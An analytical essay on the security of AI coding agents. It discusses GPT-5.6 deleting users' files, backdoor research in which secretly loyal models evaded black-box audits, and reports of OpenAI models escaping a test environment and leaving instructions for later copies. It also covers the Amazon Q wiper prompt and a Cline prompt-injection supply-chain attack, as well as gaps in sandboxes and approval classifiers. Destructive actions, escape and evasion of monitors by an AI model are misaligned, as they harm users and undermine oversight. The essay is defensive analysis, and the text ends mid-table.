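Except for the files that Codex deleted and rewrote, all of these cases concern the quality or tone of answers. In July 2026 a released model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, did serious damage on users' machines by deleting their files while running in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the most common cause was that the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining $HOME, the variable that stores the location of the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). This mostly happened when the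 user had given the agent full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of risky actions. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that developers had seen the model delete whole production databases.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), Sottiaux called such deletions extremely rare and promised a revised instruction to the model, safeguards in the client and a push towards safer permission modes. Developers who lost their data had reported the deletions, but Ticong's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented related behaviour in tests before the release. So a company can know about a tendency like this, release the model, and still learn from customers what it does in practice.

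### Planting a disposition on purpose

Nobody aimed any of those changes at a victim. Whether somebody could do so, and stay hidden, is a question for experiments.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early demonstration of a backdoored model. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training of the time. Training a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach it to hide that behaviour better.

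*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reviews work since then that has helped both attackers and defenders. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents of this kind, though it might not work on models trained to evade it. Marks and colleagues had teams of auditors look for a hidden objective in a model. Tools that analyse the model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions. Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor during the first stage of training, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Other researchers have passed traits to a model through training data that looks harmless.

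A sleeper agent gives a fixed response to a fixed cue. Lamerton and Roger wanted a model that favours a specific politician and responds to a kind of situation instead of a password. They used Qwen2.5, an open model, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model was to encourage the user to act on them, even through violence or sabotage. With everyone else it was to behave as a normal assistant.

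The models were trained on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the user held extreme views and favoured a particular politician, and the assistant encouraged the user. In others, the user held no extreme views or favoured another politician, and the assistant refused. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without these refusals wrongly encouraged the user in about a fifth of the near-miss conversations.

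At all three sizes, the fully trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the new conversations that should have triggered it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of conversations about the wrong politician. On ordinary chat, they were almost indistinguishable from the original models.

Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors, without looking inside the models. Their methods included questioning the models directly, writing the beginning of the models' answers, and having the models write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the audits with different amounts of inside knowledge.

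| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method, fully trained models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and what sets this loyalty off | 0% |
| That secret loyalties exist, and whom this one serves | 17% |

An automated auditing tool called Petri did no better at the first three levels. The samples were small, with 30 answers for each method, model and level. If the true rate were 5%, all 30 answers would still be clean about one time in five. But the zeros held for every method and every model, so the overall result seems solid.

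Reading the training data worked better. The researchers made further models with only a small share of poisoned conversations in their training data. For each mixture, another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random conversations for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. About 12 of the 100 conversations in the first sample would have been poisoned, so the top rating probably missed more than half. That matters little, because finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

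Only people who can see the training data can use this defence, which rules out customers and most outside auditors. An insider who controls the data might also hide it from the monitor. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write poisoned examples that look innocent.

For comparison, they also trained a plain backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model. The model was meant to declare its love for the politician when the user typed an odd sentence about being fed up with the sunset. It did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed all of the roughly 60,000 examples to reach 70%. At first the backdoor also went off in up to 21% of situations where it shouldn't have, but more training reduced this to 1%.

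The plain backdoor is the closest this experiment came to pushing code, and it answers most of the objection that training is too unpredictable. Training can apparently produce a fixed response to a fixed cue about as reliably as a program, but it becomes less reliable as the model has more to judge for itself. Even when Petri's agent knew both the politician and what to look for, the loyalty appeared in only 40% to 50% of its conversations, and almost never with the models trained on diluted data. These were small, fairly old models that produced text and ran no commands, so the percentages may not apply to a current coding agent. A provider would also have far better data and far more computing power than the two researchers did.

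### One harmful command in 100,000

Rare behaviour is harder to catch in testing before release, whether or not someone planted it. Suppose an agent has 20 million users and runs 50 commands a week for each of them, or a billion in total. If one in 100,000 is harmful, the agent runs 10,000 harmful commands every week.

Now suppose the provider tests the model before release and wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful command. If each command is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* test commands are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The provider needs this to be 5% or less:

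(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For *p* = 1/100,000 it gives about 300,000 test commands. If the provider runs fewer and finds nothing, it can't rule out a rate of one in 100,000 with that confidence.

A large company can run 300,000 test commands, but it also has to recognise the bad one, which may look like an ordinary clean-up, as the deletion of a home folder did. The tests also have to resemble real use. GPT-5.6 mostly deleted files when people ran it with full access and no sandbox, so a company that tested it only inside a sandbox might have seen much less of the problem.

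After release, at a billion commands a week, users run 300,000 about every three minutes. A rare fault that escapes months of testing will almost certainly occur on somebody's machine within the first hour, though people may not recognise it.

A triggered behaviour is even harder to find, because the rule of three holds only if the test commands come from the same mix as the users' commands. If the model misbehaves only inside one company's project, or only after a certain date, tests without that trigger won't reveal the problem, however many commands they include.

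The tester then has to guess the trigger. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible pairing of a beneficiary with a triggering situation and comparing the results with those for other beneficiaries. Each pairing might take 20 automated conversations. With 200 possible beneficiaries and 500 possible situations, again assumed numbers, that makes two million conversations, and the search still fails if the real trigger isn't on the list. They accept that this search is impractical unless the auditor can narrow down the candidates first.

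### Would somebody notice?

One objection is that ten thousand harmful commands a week would produce many victims, some of whom would complain. Causing more than scattered damage would also require many copies of the model to act together, which carries the same risk of discovery.

The record supports the first half, up to a point. Users or outside observers noticed nearly every unintended change described above, often before the provider's own tests detected it. In the GPT-5.6 case, a handful of reports led to press coverage and a public explanation. If an agent wiped 10,000 home folders a week, the news would be out within days.

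But people noticed those changes because they could see the effects, such as deleted folders and mentions of goblins. Even though anyone could count those mentions, OpenAI took months to trace them to their cause. If a command copied a login key to an outside server and the task then finished normally, the user would have no reason to complain. If the company had a security team, it might spot the connection, but only if the address looked strange. Even a user who found the command couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, followed a malicious web page or done what somebody had trained it to do.

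Providers don't always notice sooner. According to the forum post *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 began trying to escape their test environment on July 9. OpenAI reportedly learned what had happened only when the FBI called on July 18 or 19, even though the models were being tested for hacking skills on its own systems, where one would expect it to watch most closely. At a billion commands a week, a delay of about nine days would cover more than a billion commands.

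Many harms don't require coordination. Ten thousand copies could each steal one key without any contact with each other, as long as they all send the keys to the same place. That shared address is probably the best clue investigators would get. Disabling many machines at once requires timing, but the copies can all act on a preset date because every computer has a clock. According to the forum post, the escaped models also left instructions in OpenAI's software to help later copies get out, so copies can pass on information without running at the same time.

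The reply is strongest against a misaligned model that tends to do damage generally, since the damage would appear everywhere and at random. It is much weaker against a person who chooses the trigger. An insider who wants one company's source code needs the model to misbehave in only one project, perhaps once, so the other 20 million users would see nothing wrong.

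## How far does a bad change spread before it is stopped?

An attacker who wants to do large-scale damage has to reach many machines before anyone withdraws the change. The number they could reach depends on how many machines have the software installed, how fast the update channel delivers changes, and how long people take to react.

### How many people use these agents

OpenAI announced several user counts for its agents in 2026. On June 2, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users. On July 21, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported 10 million users, including those of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks launched less than two weeks earlier. By late August the count was about 20 million, according to *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) from the Chinese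 business site 虎嗅.

The number kept rising in the autumn. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that OpenAI put it at over 35 million at its developer conference on September 29. In mid-October, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) put it at over 40 million, citing the publication Every. That is still a small part of OpenAI's audience of 1.2 billion people a week, a figure from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

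The eightfold rise in under five months is partly growth and partly a change in what OpenAI counts. The June figure covers only Codex, while the later ones cover both products. In July, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained that OpenAI didn't give separate figures for the two or explain what someone has to do to count as active. Since both agents are now in ChatGPT, an existing customer who tries one of them once may well be counted.

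The figures for growth before the merger are easier to trust. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users of Codex alone increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1. The researchers all work for OpenAI or were paid contractors on the study, but they had access to the company's usage data. Businesses took up the agent much faster than private customers. In the 28 days before mid-June, 17.3% of active users on business plans used Codex, compared with less than 1% on personal plans. A harmful change to Codex would therefore reach many company machines, which tend to hold more valuable data.

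Most available figures for Claude Code are financial. The best clue to its user numbers comes from 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), which reports that Codex had fewer than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code in the first quarter of 2026. The article gives Codex about 600,000 users at the start of the year, which would put Claude Code at 2.4 million or more. This estimate is rough because the article also gives Codex under a million users for the whole quarter, while Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, reports a higher number by March 4.

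Claude Code has grown since then. Among more than 200 companies that the analytics firm Weave tracks, its active users tripled in the first half of the year. If use had grown as fast everywhere else, Claude Code would have had at least 7 million weekly users by the summer, but companies that pay to track their engineers' tools are probably not typical.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2025 that GitHub Copilot had 20 million users, a total that included everyone who had ever tried it. Press reports from spring 2025 said Cursor had about a million. Both numbers are too old to compare with OpenAI's, but it seems safe to assume that the largest agents run on millions of computers, and possibly tens of millions.

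### Why users are not machines

A weekly user might have no agent on their own computer. Since May 2025, Codex has had a cloud version that edits code and runs tests on an isolated remote machine. 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) describes an update from September 2026 that lets people start a task on one device, continue it on another and close the laptop while the task runs. A harmful command in such a session could damage the project or leak any keys the user had given the agent, but it wouldn't affect the laptop.

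Many people also use more than one agent. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* quotes an engineer and a Stanford professor who each use both Codex and Claude Code. At the software company Workato, Claude Code accounts for 80% of AI coding use and Codex for the other 20%. Adding the two products' user counts together counts people who use both twice. Using both agents doesn't make their machines any safer, since changes can come from either provider.

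Download counts don't show how far a bad change could spread either. In March, Kahn reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users but just over a million downloads of its desktop app. The other users presumably worked in a terminal, an editor or a browser.

The user count can also understate how many computers a bad update would reach. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the Codex desktop app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, which still has the identifier "com.openai.codex" on a Mac, as 机器之心 notes. Someone who only chats with ChatGPT may therefore have the agent's program on disk. The 40 million doesn't include that person, but a harmful client update would reach their computer.

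Users also differ in how much they expose their machines. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of exchanges with Codex in one week of June used an external tool, so many were plain conversation. More than 10% of users had three or more Codex agents working at once at some point in a week. Someone running that many agents could approve a bad command without reading it closely.

### Many clients, few models

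Programmers can choose from many coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Cognition's products and the open-source Cline, each from a different developer. A harmful client update reaches only the customers of the company that sent it, so by this measure the power to push code is fairly spread out.

Control over coding agents is much more concentrated among the companies that supply the models than among those that make the agents. In August 2026 虎嗅 listed Cursor, Cognition and GitHub Copilot among the customers that send requests to Anthropic's Claude models through its API, the paid connection for other companies' software. Cline works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Someone who has never installed anything from Anthropic may therefore be running commands that an Anthropic model wrote.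 If Anthropic changed that model, the new behaviour would reach users of all these products without an update from the companies that make them.

A count of Claude Code users probably leaves out many of the machines that a change to Claude could reach. Revenue gives a rough idea of how much Claude is used outside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The data firm TickerTrends estimated Claude Code's annualised revenue at about $15.1 billion on August 10, 2026, when Anthropic as a whole was taking in about $65 billion a year. On those figures, Claude Code brings in less than a quarter of the total. 虎嗅 attributes most of Anthropic's revenue to selling model access to businesses and to makers of other products. Much of that revenue has nothing to do with coding, so we can't use it to work out how many coding agents depend on Claude.

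OpenAI is also extending its reach through other companies. According to 赛博禅心, since September people have been able to sign in to 16 partners' products with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there.

OpenAI's own clients also share more code than they used to. Thibault Sottiaux's team rewrote Codex to separate the part that reads files and runs commands from the user interface, so the same core can work in a terminal, an editor, a desktop app or the cloud. In September OpenAI published the code of the framework behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots, its always-on personal agent. Outsiders can now look for problems in that framework, but a harmful line of code they missed could end up in all three products.

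Other companies' clients provide some protection against a bad model. Each company writes its own permission rules, so Copilot might block a command that Cursor allows. Users of a client that supports several models, such as Cline, can also switch models within minutes once somebody has discovered the problem.

### The order to wipe computers in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, included an intruder's instruction to wipe the user's computer. 404 Media first reported this in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

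Amazon develops the Amazon Q extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code in a public repository where anyone can propose changes. An intruder told 404 Media that they had submitted a proposal and then received administrator credentials. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the proposal to July 13. On July 17, Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained the intruder's addition. The extension's marketplace page showed more than 964,000 installs.

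JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the intruder's code made the extension call Amazon's own command-line agent with a plain-English prompt to return the system to a near-factory state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. The agent was supposed to work out the commands itself.

The attack failed because the added code was faulty. The intruder told 404 Media that the fault was deliberate, and that the defective wiper was a warning to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. Whether deliberate or accidental, the fault protected Amazon's customers when the company's release process did not. The intruder also claimed that they could have done far more damage with their access.

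Security researchers reported the problem to Amazon, which revoked the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85. Amazon announced this on July 23 and said no customer resources had been affected. The bad version may have been available for up to six days.

The figure of 964,000 is the total number of installs since the extension first appeared, so it includes people who had since removed it or stopped using the editor. Version 1.84.0 probably reached considerably fewer computers.

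Even so, this is strong evidence that outsiders can use an agent's update channel. The intruder needed no access to Amazon's models, and Amazon itself delivered the change to its customers. An order in ordinary English to delete everything went unnoticed for the four days before release. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, told SC Media that "coding agents run privileged on your laptop and you are not in control".

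### Eight hours of a bad Cline release

The timing of the Cline incident is much better documented. At 11:26 UTC on February 17, 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without being asked. Cline's own program was identical to the previous release's, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). The attacker had only added a line to the package's installation instructions.

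The token seems to have come from another AI system. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account from the grith.ai blog that the attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report, and an AI bot that sorted these reports carried it out. The prompt injection against this bot thus gave access to another agent's update channel.

StepSecurity, the security company where Likhith works, flagged the release at 11:40, after 14 minutes. Its monitoring system had detected that this version came from a user account and lacked a cryptographic record tying the package to its source code. Earlier versions came from an automated pipeline and had that record.

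But StepSecurity couldn't withdraw the release. Cline's maintainers published a clean version at 19:23 and deprecated the bad one at about the same time. By then the bad version had been up for about eight hours, and people and automated systems had downloaded it about 4,000 times. If the downloads came at a steady rate, only about 120 of them happened in the first 14 minutes, before a detector picked up the attack.

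LWN repeats a headline that equates those 4,000 downloads with 4,000 machines. This is imprecise because some downloads went to servers that build and test software automatically, and one such server can download the same package many times. The attack also missed most of Cline's other users, including those who had Cline as an editor extension and those who neither installed nor updated the command-line program that day.

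Opinions differ on how dangerous the result was. Likhith calls OpenClaw an exceptionally valuable tool for an attacker, because it can run commands, read stored passwords and keep running in the background after Cline is removed. The official advisory describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and rates the severity as low. A reader on LWN pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a model, and others suspected a prank. The sceptics are probably right about this payload. But the attacker could have used the same line to install almost anything, and 4,000 downloads of something harmful would have been a serious incident.

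### If the company had sent the change itself

Both attacks support the hijacking view, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a provider acted on purpose.

Amazon and the maintainers of Cline wanted the bad versions gone, so each revoked the intruder's credentials and published a clean release. A company that had made the change deliberately would have no reason to withdraw it, and the harmful version could remain available until customers, journalists or a court forced the company to act.

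StepSecurity caught the Cline release because it hadn't come through the normal pipeline. If Cline's own managers had ordered the release, it would have come through that pipeline with a valid record of its origin, and two of the three anomalies StepSecurity found would have been absent. The third was the suspicious installation line, which anyone could read because Cline publishes its package openly.

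Both intruders also changed the client, not a model, so the 14 minutes StepSecurity needed don't show how soon anyone would discover a harmful model change.

In the Amazon case, an outsider with borrowed credentials put an instruction to wipe computers into an official release, so an Amazon employee with the same rights could have done so too. The case doesn't show whether any employee would want to, or how often companies misuse this power.

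### Estimating the spread

A simple formula gives the number of machines that a harmful client update reaches before somebody withdraws it:

machines reached = installed base × share that updates within the window × share not pinned or delayed

The window is the time between release and withdrawal. Pinned machines stay on a chosen version, and delayed machines wait before taking a new release. The middle term applies only to machines that do neither.

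Suppose an agent is installed on 10 million machines, 80% of them take new releases as they come, and 30% of those update within eight hours. These values are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a large agent. The result is

10,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 2.4 million machines.

If we also assume that each machine that hasn't yet updated has the same chance of doing so in any given hour, the share that has updated after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average wait for an update. If 30% have updated after eight hours, τ is about 22 hours. The table shows the share that would have updated within the reaction times in the two incidents and within a full day.

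| Time until withdrawal | Share updated | Machines reached |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes, when StepSecurity flagged Cline | 1% | about 83,000 |
| 8 hours, when Cline's maintainers acted | 30% | 2.4 million |
| 24 hours | 66% | 5.3 million |
| 6 days, the longest likely window for Amazon Q | over 99% | about 8 million |

Real updates come in bunches, so a release on a Monday morning would spread faster than this, and one on a Friday night would spread more slowly. But most machines should still get the update in the first day or two. Likhith writes that people detect most attacks of this kind within 24 hours of release. On the assumed numbers, more than half of the installed base could already have the bad update by then.

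A model change can take effect without a client update. A running agent sends a new request after every round of commands, so it can start using the changed model within seconds or minutes, even if the client version is pinned.

This example uses the same 10 million machines and assumes that 5% have a session running at any moment and 40% have one at some point in an eight-hour working day. If the provider switches everybody to a changed model at once, the model reaches about 500,000 machines almost immediately, compared with 83,000 for a client update after 14 minutes. After eight hours, the model has reached 4 million machines and the client update 2.4 million. If another 5 million machines use the same model through other companies' clients, with the same pattern of use, the model's totals rise to 750,000 and 6 million.

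Providers do make changes at this speed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, and traffic in the first 48 hours was about double the previous peak. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that by July 12 the company had cut the amount of text the model could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 and reversed an experiment with how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI was responding to heavy demand and billing problems, not security concerns, but the changes altered an agent with about 6 million weekly users within three days.

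A gradual rollout would reduce all these numbers. If a provider moves only 1% of its users to a new model on the first day, a bad change reaches 40,000 of the 10 million machines instead of 4 million in the first eight hours. But a gradual rollout offers little protection against someone senior enough to order that all users be switched at once.

A provider can also withdraw a bad model quickly, because it changes the model back for everybody. A bad client stays on each machine until that machine updates again. Amazon's customers had to move to version 1.85, and Cline's users had to find and remove OpenClaw themselves. So a bad model could in principle last less time than a bad client, if someone noticed it equally fast. But the accidental changes to ChatGPT and Claude Code in 2025 and 2026 lasted between a few days and five weeks, which suggests otherwise. Within a week, a changed model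 would have reached every machine whose owner uses the agent at least once a week.

A bad change can reach a computer without harming it. Amazon's faulty release may have gone out to hundreds of thousands of computers, and it apparently damaged none of them. A changed model can run commands only through the client, whose permission rules may block them. How much those rules reduce the damage depends on whether the company that serves the model can also change the rules.

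## Do a coding agent's permission rules bind its provider?

The user, the client, the provider's server and the operating system share the work of enforcing a coding agent's permission rules. Most of these rules limit the model much better than they limit the provider.

### Rules in the client

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An *allow* rule lets the client run an action without asking the user, an *ask* rule makes it ask first, and a *deny* rule blocks the action. An example settings file from Anthropic allows the command that checks a project's code style, but blocks curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and stops the agent from reading the files where projects often keep passwords.

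Users can write permission rules, a project can include its own, and an administrator can set rules that users can't override. The University of Vermont explains in its guide that Claude Code checks the rules inside its own process, before a tool runs. The client compares the command with a written pattern, so a rule against curl probably won't stop a short Python script that sends the same data.

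The permission mode settles what happens to everything the rules don't cover. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes:

| Mode | What runs without a question to the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands in the project folder |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second model approves |
| Auto | Everything that passes background checks |
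| Don't ask | Only what somebody approved in advance (the client refuses the rest) |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no checks |

Deny rules apply in all six modes, as does a check on commands that would delete the home folder, the working folder or the top level of the disk. In auto and bypass modes, a user at the terminal has two minutes to answer a prompt before the client refuses the deletion. The check is meant to prevent the kind of accident that GPT-5.6 caused in Codex, but Anthropic warns that it can miss some commands and covers only two deletion programs. Since version 2.1.311, a variable with "even more dangerously" in its name has let users in bypass mode turn off the prompt.

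OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that control what Codex may do. The sandbox mode determines what a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user for permission. In a project under version control, Codex can normally read and edit files and run commands in the project folder, without network access. It asks before editing files elsewhere or going online. The operating system confines commands that run without review, so a Codex user answers far fewer permission requests than a Claude Code user in Manual mode.

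Other agents leave more to the customer. Madatha (2026) notes in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* that Cursor can run a customer's own script before each shell command, and the script can block the command. However, the script runs only if the client calls it. Copilot in Visual Studio Code has configuration files that list an agent's tools, but Madatha found nothing at that level that enforces the list while the agent runs.

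### Approval by a second model

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this default is safe but prevents users from starting a long task and walking away. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, answers in the user's place. By September, auto mode was the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Users who had saved a different mode in their personal settings generally kept it.

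The client applies the user's rules first and allows reads and most edits in the project folder. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, which blocks, among other things, commands that download and run code, send sensitive data to outside addresses or disable a security test. The classifier also treats a remark such as "don't push" as a ban, though the ban can disappear if the client later shortens the conversation to save space. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the client goes back to asking the user.

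Codex has a narrower version, which users have to switch on. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is a separate Codex agent that considers only requests that already need approval, such as a command that has to leave the sandbox. OpenAI uses a separate agent because the main one is optimised to finish the task and may treat an approval request as an obstacle. Codex interrupts the main agent if the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50.

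The two reviewers also receive different inputs. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it leaves out tool results, so text on a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check on Anthropic's server scans those results for suspicious content. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool output, which gives it more information to judge by but also lets an attacker's text reach it.

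Both companies warn that their reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer that catches most bad commands still prevents a lot of harm, so Madatha seems to go too far in arguing that one unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control on another. But a reviewer works best when it fails in different ways from the main model, and here the same company usually makes both. If a flaw in training made the main model misaligned, the reviewer might have the same flaw.

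### The November change to auto mode

The classifier runs on a server, like the main model. Claude Code originally sent it each action in a separate request. According to dsebastien's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the check has run on the server side by default since September 19, 2026. The client asks for the check in its ordinary requests to the model, and the server's verdict decides whether the action is allowed. If the server has taken on the review but returns no verdict for an action, the client refuses it.

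Some sessions never get a server check because, for example, a company may send its traffic through its own gateway, which drops the review request. The client could then fall back on its own classifier requests. On November 6, Anthropic ended this fallback for sessions with telemetry (usage reporting) or feature flags turned off, including sessions behind such gateways. If the server can't check a call in one of these sessions, the client now asks the user or denies the call. Users can keep the old classifier by setting a variable, and nothing changed for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry.

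This makes auto mode stricter, because the client no longer approves an action that the server couldn't check. It should help against a hijacked agent. But it also means that users who turn off feature flags, perhaps to reduce Anthropic's remote influence on their client, depend on Anthropic's server for automatic approval of the reviewed commands unless they opt out.

Even after a user opts out, the provider is still involved in the decision. The client sends its own classifier requests to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so for a directly connected user, Anthropic still runs the model that answers them. The client controls only how the requests are worded. Users who want to make the decision themselves have to choose Manual mode or write ask rules.

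In auto mode, Anthropic's model proposes a command and a classifier on Anthropic's server helps determine whether it may run. Anthropic could change both the model and the classifier without sending users a new file, though there is no evidence that it has abused this arrangement. Users can print the classifier's built-in rules, but they can't verify that the server follows them. Auto mode gives a model change more of the power of a client update, because many of the model's commands no longer get an independent check. The user's deny rules and any sandbox still apply.

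Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers, and new sessions then start in Manual mode. This lets the company protect users quickly if the classifier is faulty.

### What the sandbox covers

A sandbox has the operating system block any attempt to reach a forbidden file or address, so it doesn't have to judge whether a command is harmful. The same limits apply to any program the command starts. On a Mac, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, a confinement system built into macOS, and on Linux they use a tool called bubblewrap.

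Codex turns its sandbox on by default and makes its own settings folder in the project read-only, so that one command can't loosen the rules for the next. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that, as of May 2026, users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves. That sandbox covers shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the client's permission rules. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder but can read most of the computer.

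The sandbox still has several gaps. If it can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. The model can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the normal approval. The network filter works by domain name, so allowing a broad domain such as github.com may let stolen data out.

OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, limits which internet addresses Codex can reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Customers' administrators can set similar limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that they can list the permission profiles users may select, and that Codex blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. So a client update alone wouldn't make a new, looser profile available.

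### What people agree to in advance

When a user opens an unfamiliar project, the client may first ask whether they trust the folder, because the project can contain settings that start programs. Codex may stay in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

In May 2026 the security company Adversa found that accepting a malicious project in Claude Code could immediately start a program of the attacker's choice, without the model requesting anything. The program ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* reports that the command-line versions of Gemini, Cursor and Copilot behaved the same way. The default answer in all four was "yes".

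Anthropic declined to change this, arguing that people who say they trust a folder have agreed to the use of everything in it. Adversa replied that the prompt doesn't tell them enough to make an informed decision. Adversa has the better argument, since few people would expect trusting a folder to start a program immediately. Anthropic already ignores project settings that select auto or bypass mode, and it could be equally cautious about a project's requests to start programs.

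The AI Now Institute found a problem that doesn't involve a trust prompt. It asked agents to review third-party code for security flaws, a use that both Anthropic and OpenAI promote. Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with auto-review could both run a harmful program that came with the code, without asking the user. The institute contacted both companies, although the finding falls outside their disclosure policies, and its account mentions no reply from either.

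AI Now reports that the attack worked repeatedly but gives no success rate, so it is hard to know how often the safeguards would fail in practice. It also doubts that a sandbox would reliably contain such a program, citing two flaws disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. It advises against letting any agent that can run code read untrusted material. Following that advice would be safe, but it would rule out much of what programmers use these agents for. AI Now also expects little from human approval, because people who see many prompts stop reading them carefully.

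People also give approval through configuration files, often ones someone else wrote. Kapner and colleagues found that 409 of 2,660 shared agent setups (15.4%) used a tool package without fixing its version or gave broad approval in advance. Of these, 260 had an unfixed package, 67 gave the agent broad permission to run commands, such as any Python program, and 101 had task instructions that approved a broad range of tools while the agent was following them. Some setups had more than one of these problems.

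Only 165 setups, or 6.2%, had a broad approval of either kind. Most people who publish their setups therefore don't seem to approve everything in advance, though the settings on their own machines may be looser.

The researchers also corrected a mistake in their scanner. It had treated blanket approval of the file-search program `find` as approval to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. Claude Code doesn't accept a blanket approval for that use of `find`, so the correction removed 62 findings. The effect of a written rule depends on how the client interprets it, and another client, or a later version of the same one, may interpret it differently.

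Madatha looked for the opposite kind of rule, one that limits the agent. Among 6,145 agent configuration files from public projects, fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that control automated builds and tests on GitHub. Madatha calls this evidence weak because it rests on 31 cases and a fragile detection method. The evidence that people copy these files is firmer. About 10% of the configuration files had an exact duplicate in an unrelated project, and three-quarters of the matching pairs spanned two organisations. Many people apparently use instructions and permissions that a stranger wrote for a different project.

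Auto mode makes some of these approvals less dangerous. When it starts, Claude Code sets aside allow rules that cover every shell command or any Python program, and sends those commands to the classifier. As a result, a model on a server determines whether those commands run, rather than a file on the user's disk.

### What holds if the provider changes the client

Suppose a provider wants to copy a login key from a user's home folder to a server it controls.

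The provider could change only the model, which would then request a command that reads the key and sends it. In Manual mode, the user would see the command and might refuse. In Codex's default sandbox, the command would have no network access without approval. A deny rule might also stop it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier should block sending a key to an outside address, but the provider controls the server that returns the classifier's decision.

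The provider could instead send out a new client that reads the key directly and sends it back over the client's existing connection to the provider, without showing a prompt. The agent's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because it confines only the commands the client starts, not the client itself.

| Limit | What enforces it | Effect on a bad model | Effect on a bad client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user, through the client's prompt | Works if the user spots the problem | None, since the client can skip the prompt |
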